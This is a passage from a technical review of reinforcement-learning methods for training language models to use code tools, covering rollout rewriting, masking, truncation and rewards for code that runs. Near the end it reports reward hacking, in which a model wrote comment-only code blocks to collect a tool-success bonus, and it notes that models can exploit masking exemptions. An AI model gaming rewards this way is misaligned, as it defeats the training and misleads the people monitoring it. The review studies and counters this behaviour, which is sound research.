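GRPO-RoC selects among whole rollouts, so it helps little when every successful rollout contains tool errors, as often happens with small models early in training. CLEANER edits the rollout instead.

When a call fails, CLEANER sets the turn aside and temporarily shows the model the error. The model then gets up to three attempts to write new reasoning and code. If one runs, CLEANER rewrites the history as if the working code had come first, and the rollout continues. This addresses both harms by removing the error from the training data and from the context for later steps. If all the attempts fail, CLEANER has no correction to insert.

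The system also has to decide which reasoning should accompany the new code. It compares the two programs with a function from Python's standard library, which computes

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of both programs. At 0.5 or above, the system treats the failure as a slip, keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the code. Below 0.5, it assumes that the approach has changed and replaces the reasoning as well.

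The greatest-common-divisor program from earlier is 54 characters long without its import line and 66 with it. All 54 characters match, so the similarity is 2 × 54 / (54 + 66) = 0.9, and the system keeps the original reasoning. Keeping it is correct here, but character overlap is only a rough measure of whether two programs use the same method. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign leaves the similarity close to 1, although the new code may contradict the original reasoning. Replacing the reasoning is also risky, because the model wrote the new version in response to an error that the record no longer contains.

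Rewriting also affects the probabilities used in the update. The algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated the rollout, and this ratio determines how far that probability can still move. The model wrote the correction after seeing the error, but the edited record no longer contains the error. Suppose `import` had a probability of 0.9 after a message about a missing module and has only 0.2 in the clean history. If the algorithm kept the old value of 0.9, the ratio would start at 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, before any update. In a rollout with a positive advantage, the token would get less than a quarter of its normal update. With a negative advantage, it would get none, because the ratio would already be past the limit on how far it can fall.

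Xu and colleagues therefore recompute the probabilities in the edited context, so that every ratio starts at 1. The update then treats the correction as an ordinary first attempt, even though the model wouldn't normally have written it at that point. This makes the method closer to imitating corrected examples than to standard reinforcement learning.

### How much CLEANER gained

Xu and colleagues compared CLEANER with the same training recipe without the rewriting. The recipe used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both runs started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and lasted 250 steps. CLEANER's main results come from tests in which the rewriting was still active, so a separate column gives the model's scores without that help. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and all figures are percentages:

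| Benchmark | DAPO baseline | CLEANER, rewriting on | CLEANER, rewriting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.6 |

Rewriting during the test accounted for 2.5 of the 7.7 points gained on AIME 2025. There was almost no gain on LiveCodeBench V6, although the score on all of LiveCodeBench rose from 49.5 to 54.9 percent. The model's chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 16 attempts stayed at about 84 percent, so it seems to have become more reliable on that set without solving more of its problems.

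CLEANER's advantage also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With half the learning rate, the baseline scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2025 and CLEANER scored 64.2, a difference of about a quarter of a problem on a 30-problem test. Much of the large gap in the table therefore arose because the baseline did worse at the higher rate. Being able to train at a higher rate is an advantage, but a smaller one than that gap suggests. The gain on AIME 2024 held up better, at 3.9 points with the lower rate.

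With an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CLEANER gained about 4 points on each AIME set and on GPQA, and 0.1 points on LiveCodeBench V6. These experiments covered only two small models. Small models make more coding mistakes than large ones, so the benefit may shrink as models get better at programming.

Xu and colleagues also used the discarded code, pairing each failed call with its correction and training the model to prefer the correction. They applied this extra signal only to the tokens of the call. The model became slightly better at repairing snippets but no better at complex problems, and training eventually collapsed. One explanation they give is that many later failures began in the reasoning, which penalising the code alone did not correct.

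### Repairing rollouts before reinforcement learning

*Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repair rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. Its system, AutoTraj, generates several rollouts for each of 10,000 questions, with at most three tool calls per rollout. It scores the rollouts with correct answers for confidence, length and repetition. Those that score below a threshold count as low quality, as do all rollouts with wrong answers. The language model then rewrites the low-quality rollouts, and AutoTraj keeps the rewrites that pass the same scoring.

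The repaired rollouts and the good originals form a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 examples. Pairs of a repaired rollout and its original also train a reward model to recognise the better of the two. During reinforcement learning, this model adds a bonus for rollout quality, but only when the final answer earns some credit.

AutoTraj averaged 34.4 percent over nine benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.0 percent for Tool-Star, a similar method that used 54,000 fine-tuning examples. The evidence for the repair step is weak. Gong and colleagues tested a version without repaired rollouts, which averaged 28.77 percent on four benchmarks, and a version that had them but skipped reinforcement learning, which averaged 28.84 percent. They call the difference a significant drop, but it is only 0.07 points. The full system averaged 34.95 percent on the same four benchmarks,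 and most of its lead over either version comes from AIME 2024, where it solved seven of 30 problems and the other versions each solved one or two.

Unlike the test described earlier, which fixes only the code, AutoTraj's repairer can also change the reasoning. Its success therefore doesn't show that the original failure was a tool error.

The confidence score is a separate concern because it gives a rollout 0 for containing words such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". These words can be a sign of aimless hesitation, but a model also needs them when there is reason to recheck its work. Rollouts from AutoTraj's finished model averaged only 251 tokens, which leaves little room to find and fix a mistake.

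### Debugging as a skill

All three methods assume that a rollout without errors is a better example than one with a mistake and a recovery. That is reasonable if the model will seldom make mistakes in use, but *ReflectPO* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to reflect on their errors, suggests that mistakes are common. Across two tool-use benchmarks, 83.7 percent of rollouts contained an error, and the agents recovered without help from only 18.7 percent of the faulty steps.

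Outcome rewards appear to teach models to recover from mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after GRPO training by putting both versions in identical situations in a programming task that allows repeated attempts. The trained version wrote better code than the untrained one in only 46.8 percent of ordinary situations, but in 67.3 percent of those where the researchers had just inserted a mistake. After these mistakes, the trained version solved the task 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the untrained one.

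The same training raised the reward for whole rollouts by 0.33 but lowered the average quality of a single attempt by 0.10. This fits the earlier formula, because when a model has plenty of turns left, a failed attempt hardly lowers its chance of success, so the model is under little pressure to get the code right the first time.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, makes mistakes more expensive without editing any rollouts. For each group, the system picks a turn limit at random, between a tenth of the usual maximum and all of it, and tells the model how many turns it has. With a tight limit a failed call can cost the whole task, and with a generous one there is still time to debug. The table gives the chance of solving a programming task at least once in eight attempts:

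| Turns allowed in the test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the maximum | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| The maximum | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

Ordinary training made the model worse when it had little time to recover. BudgetMix improved its results under both limits, which suggests that a model can learn to make careful first attempts and debug well at the same time.

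A model that has only practised with reliable tools can also give up too easily. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested one such model with tools that failed temporarily. In 380 of its 808 failures, the model made no further call, often telling the user to try again later. Training with various disturbances reduced total failures to 702, and the model made no further call in about 240 of them. This is only indirect evidence against CLEANER, because the clean training here used working tools rather than rewritten rollouts.

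Xu and colleagues left 30 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's rollouts unedited so that it would keep its ability to debug. They did not report results for other proportions, so it is unclear whether 30 percent was necessary or enough. The 4-billion-parameter model did well when the rewriting was switched off and it had to deal with its own errors, so it could clearly still recover from them.

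Pu and colleagues go further and treat long rollouts with recoveries as the examples an agent most needs. They don't limit the length of a single turn, because a limit would cut these rollouts short. They also weight every token equally. The original form of GRPO averages the loss within each rollout first, so each token in a 4,000-token rollout counts a quarter as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. Averaging this way instead lowered the AppWorld score by 5.4 points. Long rollouts need not contain errors, though, so this result supports the value of long rollouts more directly than the value of recovery.

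*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a method for training models to recover from their own failed tool calls. A simulator writes diagnostic feedback on a failed rollout, and the model generates several new continuations from that point and trains on them.

Whether an error is worth keeping probably depends on whether the model could have avoided it. Python's syntax and SymPy's functions are the same in every task, so a model can learn to get them right the first time. But suppose a program fails because a column in a data file is called "Date_2" instead of "Date", and only the error message reveals the name. If CLEANER rewrites the record so that the model uses "Date_2" from the start, training rewards it for guessing. It would be better for the model to learn to look at the file first, or to read the message and adapt. This could be why cleaning looks useful in mathematics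 while Pu and colleagues value recovery on AppWorld, where the model has to find out how unfamiliar apps behave.

### What the methods cost

GRPO-RoC generates twice as many rollouts but uses only half of them in the update. Xu and colleagues cite estimates that generation takes more than 80 percent of the time in reinforcement learning. At 80 percent, doubling generation time makes each step 1.8 times as long. The shorter responses offset some of the added time, and Shang and colleagues still finished training in a week on 64 GPUs.

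CLEANER generates extra text only after a failure, and much of it replaces retries that the model would have made anyway. It also recomputes probabilities for the edited part of each rollout. Leaving the rewriting on during evaluation raised the running time from 106 to 115 minutes. Xu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model in about four days on four GPUs, but they don't report the baseline's training time.

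AutoTraj makes its repairs once, before reinforcement learning, but then has to run a reward model on the rollouts that get credit for their answers. BudgetMix needs no additional model or rollouts, and its tighter limits should make many rollouts shorter.

CLEANER needs less computation per step, which makes it attractive for small models, but it hasn't been shown to be the better method. Xu and colleagues list rStar2-Agent's published scores beside their own, but those scores come from a 14-billion-parameter model with a different starting point and training data. A fair comparison would train the same model with each method, using the same amount of computation, and test both how well each version recovers from errors and how often it avoids them.

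## Failed rollouts that contain sound reasoning

The penalty for a failed rollout also applies to the turns in which the model reasoned well, just as a failed tool call in a successful rollout still earns +1. The damage grows with the number of turns, because a late failure penalises more sound reasoning.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and counted its first search as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a rollout with the right answer. By step 140, about 60 percent of the rollouts with wrong answers had started with a correct search. In one pair, both rollouts looked up the winner of rugby league's 2015 NRL grand final and retrieved identical text. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and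 succeeded, while the other answered "North Queensland" and failed. GRPO therefore reinforced a search in one rollout and penalised nearly the same search in the other. (A less strict checker might have accepted both answers.)

### How tool output unsettles a model

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in mathematics with a Python interpreter. They trained Qwen base models without first fine-tuning them on worked examples. Training was stable when the model wrote a single response with at most one block of code. When it could read the output and continue over several turns, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

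Their explanation begins with tool output, such as a traceback or a 16-digit fraction, that is unlike most of the text the model learned from. The model still reads this masked output, and its predictions for the next tokens become less certain. Sampling then picks improbable tokens more often, and these join the context for the next turn, making it even less like the training text. In a rollout that Xue and colleagues plotted, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, improbable stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

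Bai and colleagues had already warned that such shifts accumulate as a model uses its tools more. Deng and colleagues found a matching pattern in two Qwen models, where the likelihood of their responses fell with every round of tool use.

### Why improbable tokens cause large updates

Xue and colleagues worked out how strongly one token pulls on the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Unless the cap on the step size has switched the token off, the size of its gradient is

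(1 / N) × ρ × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + sum of P(j)²)

N is the number of tokens the model wrote in the rollout, c is the token it chose, and the sum runs over all possible tokens j.

The importance ratio, ρ, is the token's current probability divided by its original one, as in the discussion of CLEANER. It starts at 1 and changes when the system makes several updates from the same batch. The next term, |A|, is the size of the advantage. It is largest for a rare failure on an easy task or a rare success on a hard one, so the gradient is largest in those cases too.

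The square root measures how surprising the token was. Making token c more likely raises its logit in proportion to 1 − P(c) and lowers every other logit in proportion to P(j). Adding up the squares of these changes gives the expression under the root. A few cases show its range:

| Probability of the chosen token | Other possible tokens | Square-root factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | One, with probability 0.01 | 0.014 |
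| 0.01 | One, with probability 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 99, each with probability 0.01 | 0.995 |

In the first two rows the model has the same two options, but choosing the unlikely one produces a gradient 99 times as large. The factor never exceeds √2 (about 1.41), so it can keep gradients high but not make them explode.

The importance ratio can make a token's gradient much larger. In a failed rollout, the update is meant to make each token less likely, and the cap applies only once the probability has fallen far enough. If updates to other text raise the token's probability, the cap does not limit the ratio. A token that had a probability of 0.5 can reach a ratio of at most 2, but one that had a probability of 0.0005 reaches a ratio of 20 by rising to just 0.01. With a square-root factor of 1.40, the rarer token's gradient is then about 2,000 times that of a token with a probability of 0.99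 and a ratio of 1, for the same advantage and rollout length.

This fits the earlier finding that training was much more stable with one update per batch than with four, because a single update keeps the ratios at or near 1. The formula covers only the logits, though. The size of the change in the model's weights also depends on the rest of the network and on how the gradients of different tokens combine.

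### Masking rollouts with a void turn

Xue and colleagues used void turns as a visible sign that a rollout had broken down. A void turn contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical void turns contain half a program or repetitive text, or stop early because the model sampled the token that ends its response. Void turns are rare in successful rollouts.

SimpleTIR masks the whole rollout if any turn is void. If it masked only the void turn, later turns might still contain improbable tokens with large gradients, and the sound turns before it would still be penalized for the eventual failure. Xue and colleagues argue that such penalties teach a model to avoid multi-turn work altogether.

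The table compares SimpleTIR with four alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter model. It gives each method's best score, in percent, within 1,000 gradient steps, because some of the runs were unstable. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Masking the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
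| Masking the tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stopping at a void turn but still scoring the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The same base model reached 22.1 percent on AIME 2024 when trained on text alone, and 20.8 percent after ordinary multi-turn training with an interpreter. The often-quoted rise from 22.1 to 50.5 percent combines the benefits of the tool and of stable training. The rise from 20.8 to 50.5 percent better measures what masking contributed. Stopping rollouts at the void turn produced little of that gain, which suggests that keeping them out of the update mattered more than cutting them short.

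The comparison between SimpleTIR and the two token filters is weaker than it looks, because they differ both in how they detect trouble and in how much they remove. The token filters mask single tokens and leave the penalty on the rest of the rollout. Masking whole rollouts that contain unusually improbable text would separate the two effects. Still, there is good reason to distrust a filter based on probability alone, because a simple threshold removes useful tokens along with noise. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) shows that improbable tokens include both irrelevant noise and words such as "wait" and "perhaps", with which a model starts to reconsider.

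Training can also be stabilised by first fine-tuning the model on worked examples, as ReTool did. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SimpleTIR reached 59.9 percent on AIME 2024, about 7 points less than ReTool, and the two were level on AIME 2025. Newer, much smaller models have since passed all these scores, so SimpleTIR is now useful mainly for its explanation of the instability.

### Another explanation for the collapse

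Deng and colleagues argue that improbable tokens in failed rollouts can't fully explain the collapse, because PPO works with the same kind of tool output and is more stable than GRPO. They trace the collapse to steps that successful and failed rollouts share. When the update penalises a correct search in a failed rollout, it also makes the same search less likely in successful ones.

In their runs, the likelihood of correct responses stagnated and then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward was still rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply and the gradients exploded, so the problem was not visible in the reward curve until late. The explanations are compatible, since falling likelihood produces more improbable tokens, which cause the large gradients that Xue and colleagues describe.

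Their remedy keeps the failed rollouts and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies whenever an update makes a turn less likely in a rollout with a non-negative advantage, and it covers only the tokens whose probability fell. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen models they tried, and the penalty prevented this on all four. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 48.0 percent. The lower figure comes from GRPO's best version before collapse, so the collapse does not inflate the gain.

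Masking may therefore be less essential than Xue and colleagues' results suggest, at least for search. However, Deng and colleagues did not compare their penalty with SimpleTIR, and the result may not carry over to code because a search query is much shorter than a program.

### Does masking hide failures from the model?

A model can't learn directly from a failure that is left out of the update. In an example from SimpleTIR, the problem asks for the inradius of a triangle, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it. The model wrote code that gave an inradius of about 2.14, which is impossible because the triangle contains circles of radius 34. Python also rounded the division before the algebra package turned it into a fraction, so the sandbox returned 4822752356869193/2251799813685248 instead of 272/127. The model's text later became nonsense. Masking this rollout removes the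 dangerous gradients, but it also removes a deserved penalty for a reasoning error.

The objection has limited force for void turns. Successful rollouts rarely contain them, so reinforcing success already makes them less likely. When Xue and colleagues did score rollouts with void turns, the model learned far less.

The objection is stronger for truncated rollouts, which the system cuts off at a limit on length or turns. Suppose a group of eight contains two successes, two wrong answers and four truncated rollouts:

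| Treatment of the truncated rollouts | Each success | Each wrong answer | Each truncated rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scored 0, then masked | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Removed before scoring | +1 | −1 | No update |

Removing truncated rollouts first creates the same incentive described earlier for server crashes, because a model receives −1 for a wrong answer but no penalty for failing to finish. A model can also run over the limit much more easily than it can crash a server.

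*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a research agent, uses a version of the middle row. Truncated rollouts get a negative reward that counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but their tokens are left out of the update. Computing the group statistics before masking the tokens is a mistake for server crashes, but it is easier to defend for truncation because finishing within the limit is part of the task. The system also ends a rollout at the first malformed tool call and treats it as a format violation.

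### The dispute over truncated rollouts

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without tools. They argued for masking truncated rollouts because penalising them can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which confuses the model. Masking these rollouts raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 percent.

*DAPO* then reintroduced a length penalty in a gentler form. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, falls steadily to −1 at 20,480 tokens, and stays there. A rollout of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5 from its reward. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41 percent. *DAPO* therefore supports masking over a crude penalty, but offers little evidence for leaving length unpenalized.

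The developers of GRPO-RoC, the method that resamples successful rollouts, tried masking but dropped it because it brought no benefit and increased the share of rollouts that exceeded the length limit. They suspected that many of these rollouts were repetitive and that, without a penalty, the model got no training signal to stop. After they restored the penalty, the model soon shortened its responses whenever truncation spiked. *VL Norm* (2025) reports a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles. Masking produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, but neither improved accuracy.

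*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and each stage compared masking with a negative reward. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30 percent of outputs were too long at the start. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalty gave better results:

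| Benchmark | Truncated rollouts masked | Truncated rollouts penalised |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench V5 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The AIME 2024 difference could be chance, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from sampling alone. The gap on LiveCodeBench V6 is more convincing. The model trained with masking still scored lower when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, so the token limit alone doesn't explain the gap.

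*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, reports the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. Masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and shortened responses. At 20,000 tokens it helped little, lengthened responses, and mostly removed unproductive text.

Masking may help when the token limit cuts off work that could have succeeded, and do harm when the limit mostly catches loops. The size of the limit alone can't explain the results, because the GRPO-RoC developers saw no benefit from masking even with limits of only 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Their model's responses began at about 1,000 tokens and settled at around 4,000 in the first stage, so if it wrote 8,000, it was probably stuck. The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* model began with responses averaging over 5,000 tokens, so many of its truncated rollouts may just have needed more room.

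*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) comes close to testing this on coding models. Its method masks truncated responses that contain no repeated sequences and have not already given an incorrect answer, and still penalizes the rest. This gave more stable training and a higher final score than masking all truncated responses or none. Masking more truncated responses made responses lengthen faster and become less varied.

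Developers can also avoid the choice by interrupting the model's reasoning so that it gives an answer the verifier can score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes doing this at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, with a phrase such as "Okay, time is up". Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance.

The other solution is to raise the token limit. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter search agent gave a valid answer 99.88 percent of the time with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but only 66.97 percent with 64,000. Under the lower limit, response length and tool use fell sharply after constant truncation. The model had apparently learned to stop searching, as one would expect when training penalises sound but unfinished work.

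### When to score, mask or give partial credit

After removing rollouts that failed because of a server fault, the system should treat the remaining failures according to whether each is evidence that the model could have made a better choice. It should also consider whether the update can use that evidence without a few improbable tokens dominating it.

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The model finished and gave a wrong answer | Score it as a failure |
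| The model repeated itself until it reached the limit | Score it as a failure |
| The model reached the limit while still making progress | Mask it, raise the limit or ask for an answer |
| A void turn shows that the text broke down | Mask the whole rollout |
| A step in a failed rollout matches one in a successful rollout | Reduce the penalty on that step |

The approach in the first row penalizes some sound reasoning, which is tolerable as long as the same reasoning appears more often in successful rollouts. Masking every failure would remove all penalties and leave little signal for distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

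Masking should also be temporary, because stronger models may seldom produce void turns, and a void turn from a model whose text is otherwise coherent might be an ordinary mistake that should be penalized. If the share of masked rollouts rises during training, the model is probably exploiting the exemption or the limit is too tight, and reading a sample will usually show which. Xue and colleagues doubt that void turns are a useful sign outside this kind of tool use, and their ablations cover one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

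The evidence on truncation is broader but comes mostly from reasoning without tools. A tool-using rollout can reach its limit because the sandbox printed thousands of lines, even if the model reasons concisely. The condition "still making progress" is also hard to check. Repetition is only a rough guide, as the GRPO-RoC developers found when they tried a repetition filter.

Partial credit has the weakest support. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that contribute most to making correct answers less likely. This improved mathematics results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that did not use tools. Deng and colleagues tested their method, which protects shared steps indirectly, only on search. Matching steps is harder in code than comparing retrieved documents, because different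 programs can implement the same method and a one-character difference can change what a program does.

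## Rewarding code for running

A sandbox can check whether a program parses and finishes without having to judge its reasoning. This makes running code the easiest kind of partial credit to give, and many developers add a bonus for code that runs or a penalty for code that doesn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a syntax error and a near miss both score 0.
2. If every rollout in a group scores 0, the group contributes nothing to learning.
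3. Code that runs is closer to being right than code that doesn't.
4. So the reward should pay for running.

The first step is true by definition, though it matters less in tool-integrated reasoning, where a model can recover from a failed call and still earn full reward. The second step follows from the formula for the advantage, so the open question is how often it happens. The last two steps need evidence.

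### How often a group teaches nothing

*DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2027) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on programming problems and compared several rewards. The rollouts in 66 percent of groups had nearly identical scores with a binary reward, compared with 43 percent when the reward was the share of tests passed. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 60 to 70 percent of groups with a binary reward and a model of the same size that could revise each program up to three times.

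The problem is common, but these figures also count groups in which every rollout succeeded. Rewarding code for running can't help those groups, so the share it could help is smaller than these figures.

Having fewer uninformative groups also doesn't guarantee a better model, because the differences between scores have to reflect something worth learning. Wang, Li and Cheng included AceCoder, which scores programs with a learned reward model. It left only 14 percent of groups uninformative, yet its average over six benchmarks was 48.5 percent, about the same as the 48.4 percent from using the share of tests passed as the reward.

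When every rollout in a group is wrong, a bonus for running code has a large effect however small it is, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but seven run and one crashes. With a bonus of 0.05 for running, the crash gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A group with one wrong answer and seven correct ones would get the same advantages, and a bonus of 5 would produce them too.

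### Does running lead to being right?

A program must run to pass its tests. In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python and found that code ran successfully more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones. But running is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. The bonus would go to the earlier greatest common divisor program that uses the wrong method, but not to the one that only lacks an import.

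DHRCL, the method that Wang, Li and Cheng propose, rewards valid syntax, successful execution, the share of tests passed and similarity to a reference solution. It changes the emphasis in stages, starting with syntax. Compared with a binary reward, it changed the results of the trained model's programs as follows:

| Result | Binary reward | DHRCL |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Crash | 8.7% | 5.9% |
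| Timeout | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answer | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| All tests passed | 47.9% | 50.3% |

The share of programs that failed to run fell by 6.5 percentage points. The share that ran and gave a correct answer rose by 2.4 points, and the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose by 4.1. These are net changes from a method with several parts, so they don't show what happened to any particular program, but they suggest that getting more code to run mostly produced more wrong answers.

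The same experiments give the best controlled evidence for rewarding execution at all, because they used three random seeds. Rewarding only the share of tests passed gave an average score of 48.4 percent. Adding a reward for execution gave 48.8 percent, adding one for syntax gave 49.0, and adding both gave 49.7. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the 0.4-point gain from execution alone could be noise, but the 1.3-point gain from both is probably real.

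### Five designs and their tests

Other developers have used quite different amounts of reward for code that runs. *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer general questions by writing Python that searches the web and reads files. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about images by writing code that crops or marks them. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) aimed for programs that are fast as well as correct. *From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems in Prolog, a logic programming language that is rare in training data.

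| Design | Score for the result | Score for running |
|---|---|---|
| TORL | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | −0.5 if the response contains code that does not run |
| Tool-R1 | 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct, 0 if wrong | 0.3 × the share of code blocks that parse, plus 0.3 × the share of those that run |
| CodeDance | A reward for a correct answer and one for format | −0.5 for each turn whose code fails, plus a term that depends on difficulty |
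| RLPF | At least 0.15 if correct, and more if fast | −0.05 for no program, 0 if it does not compile, +0.05 if it crashes, +0.10 for wrong output |
| Prolog study | +1 if correct, −1 for wrong output | −0.5 for a syntax error, −0.1 for a timeout or no output |

Li and colleagues left the deduction out of their main TORL runs and tested it separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the model was already learning to write working code, since the share of code that ran rose throughout training without the deduction. By default, the system ran only one block of code per response, so the model could not retry after a crash and the outcome reward already discouraged crashes.

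In the Tool-R1 experiments, rewarding code for parsing and running raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, from 27 to 31 of 165 questions (16.36 to 18.79 percent). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had already made a larger gain, from 15 questions to 27, by training only on questions that the model answered correctly between 20 and 80 percent of the time. This filtering also makes groups more likely to contain both successes and failures, and it doesn't alter the reward.

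CodeDance targets its penalty more precisely, applying it to the tokens of the failed turn and carrying a fifth of it back to the turn before. If the second of three turns fails, the three turns score −0.1, −0.5 and 0 before normalisation. A successful rollout can therefore keep the credit for its answer while its failed call is penalised separately, which isn't possible with a single advantage for the whole rollout. Removing this penalty made code fail more often but lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks only from 68.1 to 67.5 percent.

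RLPF appears to show by far the largest benefit from a ladder of scores for failed programs. Jing and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote correct programs for 11.1 percent of 306 test tasks. Training with the full reward raised this to 54.6 percent, while training without the ladder raised it to only 39.5 percent. But a plain binary reward, also without the ladder, reached 50.0 percent. Removing either of two small bonuses for speed lowered the result by about 14 points, nearly as much as removing the ladder. Because these drops are so similar and each version ran with only one seed, variation between runs is a plausible explanation. Jing and colleagues say the results can't establish that each part is necessary. A clearer test would add the ladder to the binary reward and change nothing else.

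### Two rankings of the same four failures

RLPF ranks failures by how far the program got, as *CodeRL* did in 2022. The Prolog study ranks wrong output lowest, below a syntax error. For example, suppose a model makes four attempts at a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Three use a correct method, but one has a missing bracket, one a missing import, and one a typo that makes it loop forever. The fourth just prints the smaller number.

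A binary reward gives all four an advantage of 0. The two graded scales give the following, if a crash counts as a failure to execute in the Prolog scale and a timeout counts as an unsuccessful run in RLPF:

| Program | RLPF reward | RLPF advantage | Prolog reward | Prolog advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, missing bracket | 0 | −1.41 | −0.5 | +0.08 |
| Right method, missing import | 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.08 |
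| Right method, endless loop | 0.05 | 0 | −0.1 | +1.33 |
| Wrong method, prints a number | 0.10 | +1.41 | −1 | −1.49 |

RLPF's scale reinforces only the wrong method and penalises a correct one for a missing bracket, so the model learns to write code that finishes and prints something. The Prolog scale rightly penalises the wrong method, but it mainly reinforces the endless loop.

If a fifth attempt succeeds and gets a reward of 1, the wrong method falls from +1.41 to −0.37 under RLPF, and the other three failures get between −0.50 and −0.63. RLPF's rewards for different failures are so close together that the differences matter mainly when no attempt succeeds. On the Prolog scale, the endless loop still gets +0.18, because its reward of −0.1 is above the group's mean of −0.22.

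The Prolog scale also makes it worthwhile not to answer. If a program has a probability p of being correct and otherwise prints a wrong result, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is better than the −0.1 for a timeout only when p is above 0.45. On harder problems, a model would score higher by printing nothing. This discourages attempts on the problems where the model has most to learn, though it could be sensible for a finished product, where a wrong answer may do more harm than none. Pennino and colleagues wanted to favour runnable code early in training, which explains why a syntax error is penalised more than a timeout. They did not compare their order with any other, so its effect on their results is unknown.

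### Comment-only code and endless searches

The usual objection to rewarding code for running is that a model can get the reward without doing anything useful. It can collect a bonus for code that runs by writing trivial code, and it can avoid a penalty for code that fails by writing only code too simple to fail or by no longer using tools.

Song, Li and colleagues tried a reward in the style of DeepEyes, an earlier system for reasoning about images. The reward included a bonus for successful tool calls when the final answer was correct. In one rollout, the model wrote a code block that contained only a comment that no code was needed because the answer was visible in the image. The block ran without error, so the training log showed a tool success rate of 100 percent. The model also used tools more than it needed to. Compared with a reward for the answer and format alone, the bonus raised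 the average number of turns from 1.42 to 2.26 and lowered average accuracy from 66.8 to 65.6 percent.

Their fix makes the bonus depend on how many rollouts in the group are correct. If none are, the bonus is multiplied by about 0.68. The multiplier falls as more rollouts are correct, and the bonus becomes a small penalty once about 85 percent are. When they removed the penalty, tool use kept rising during training with little gain in accuracy.

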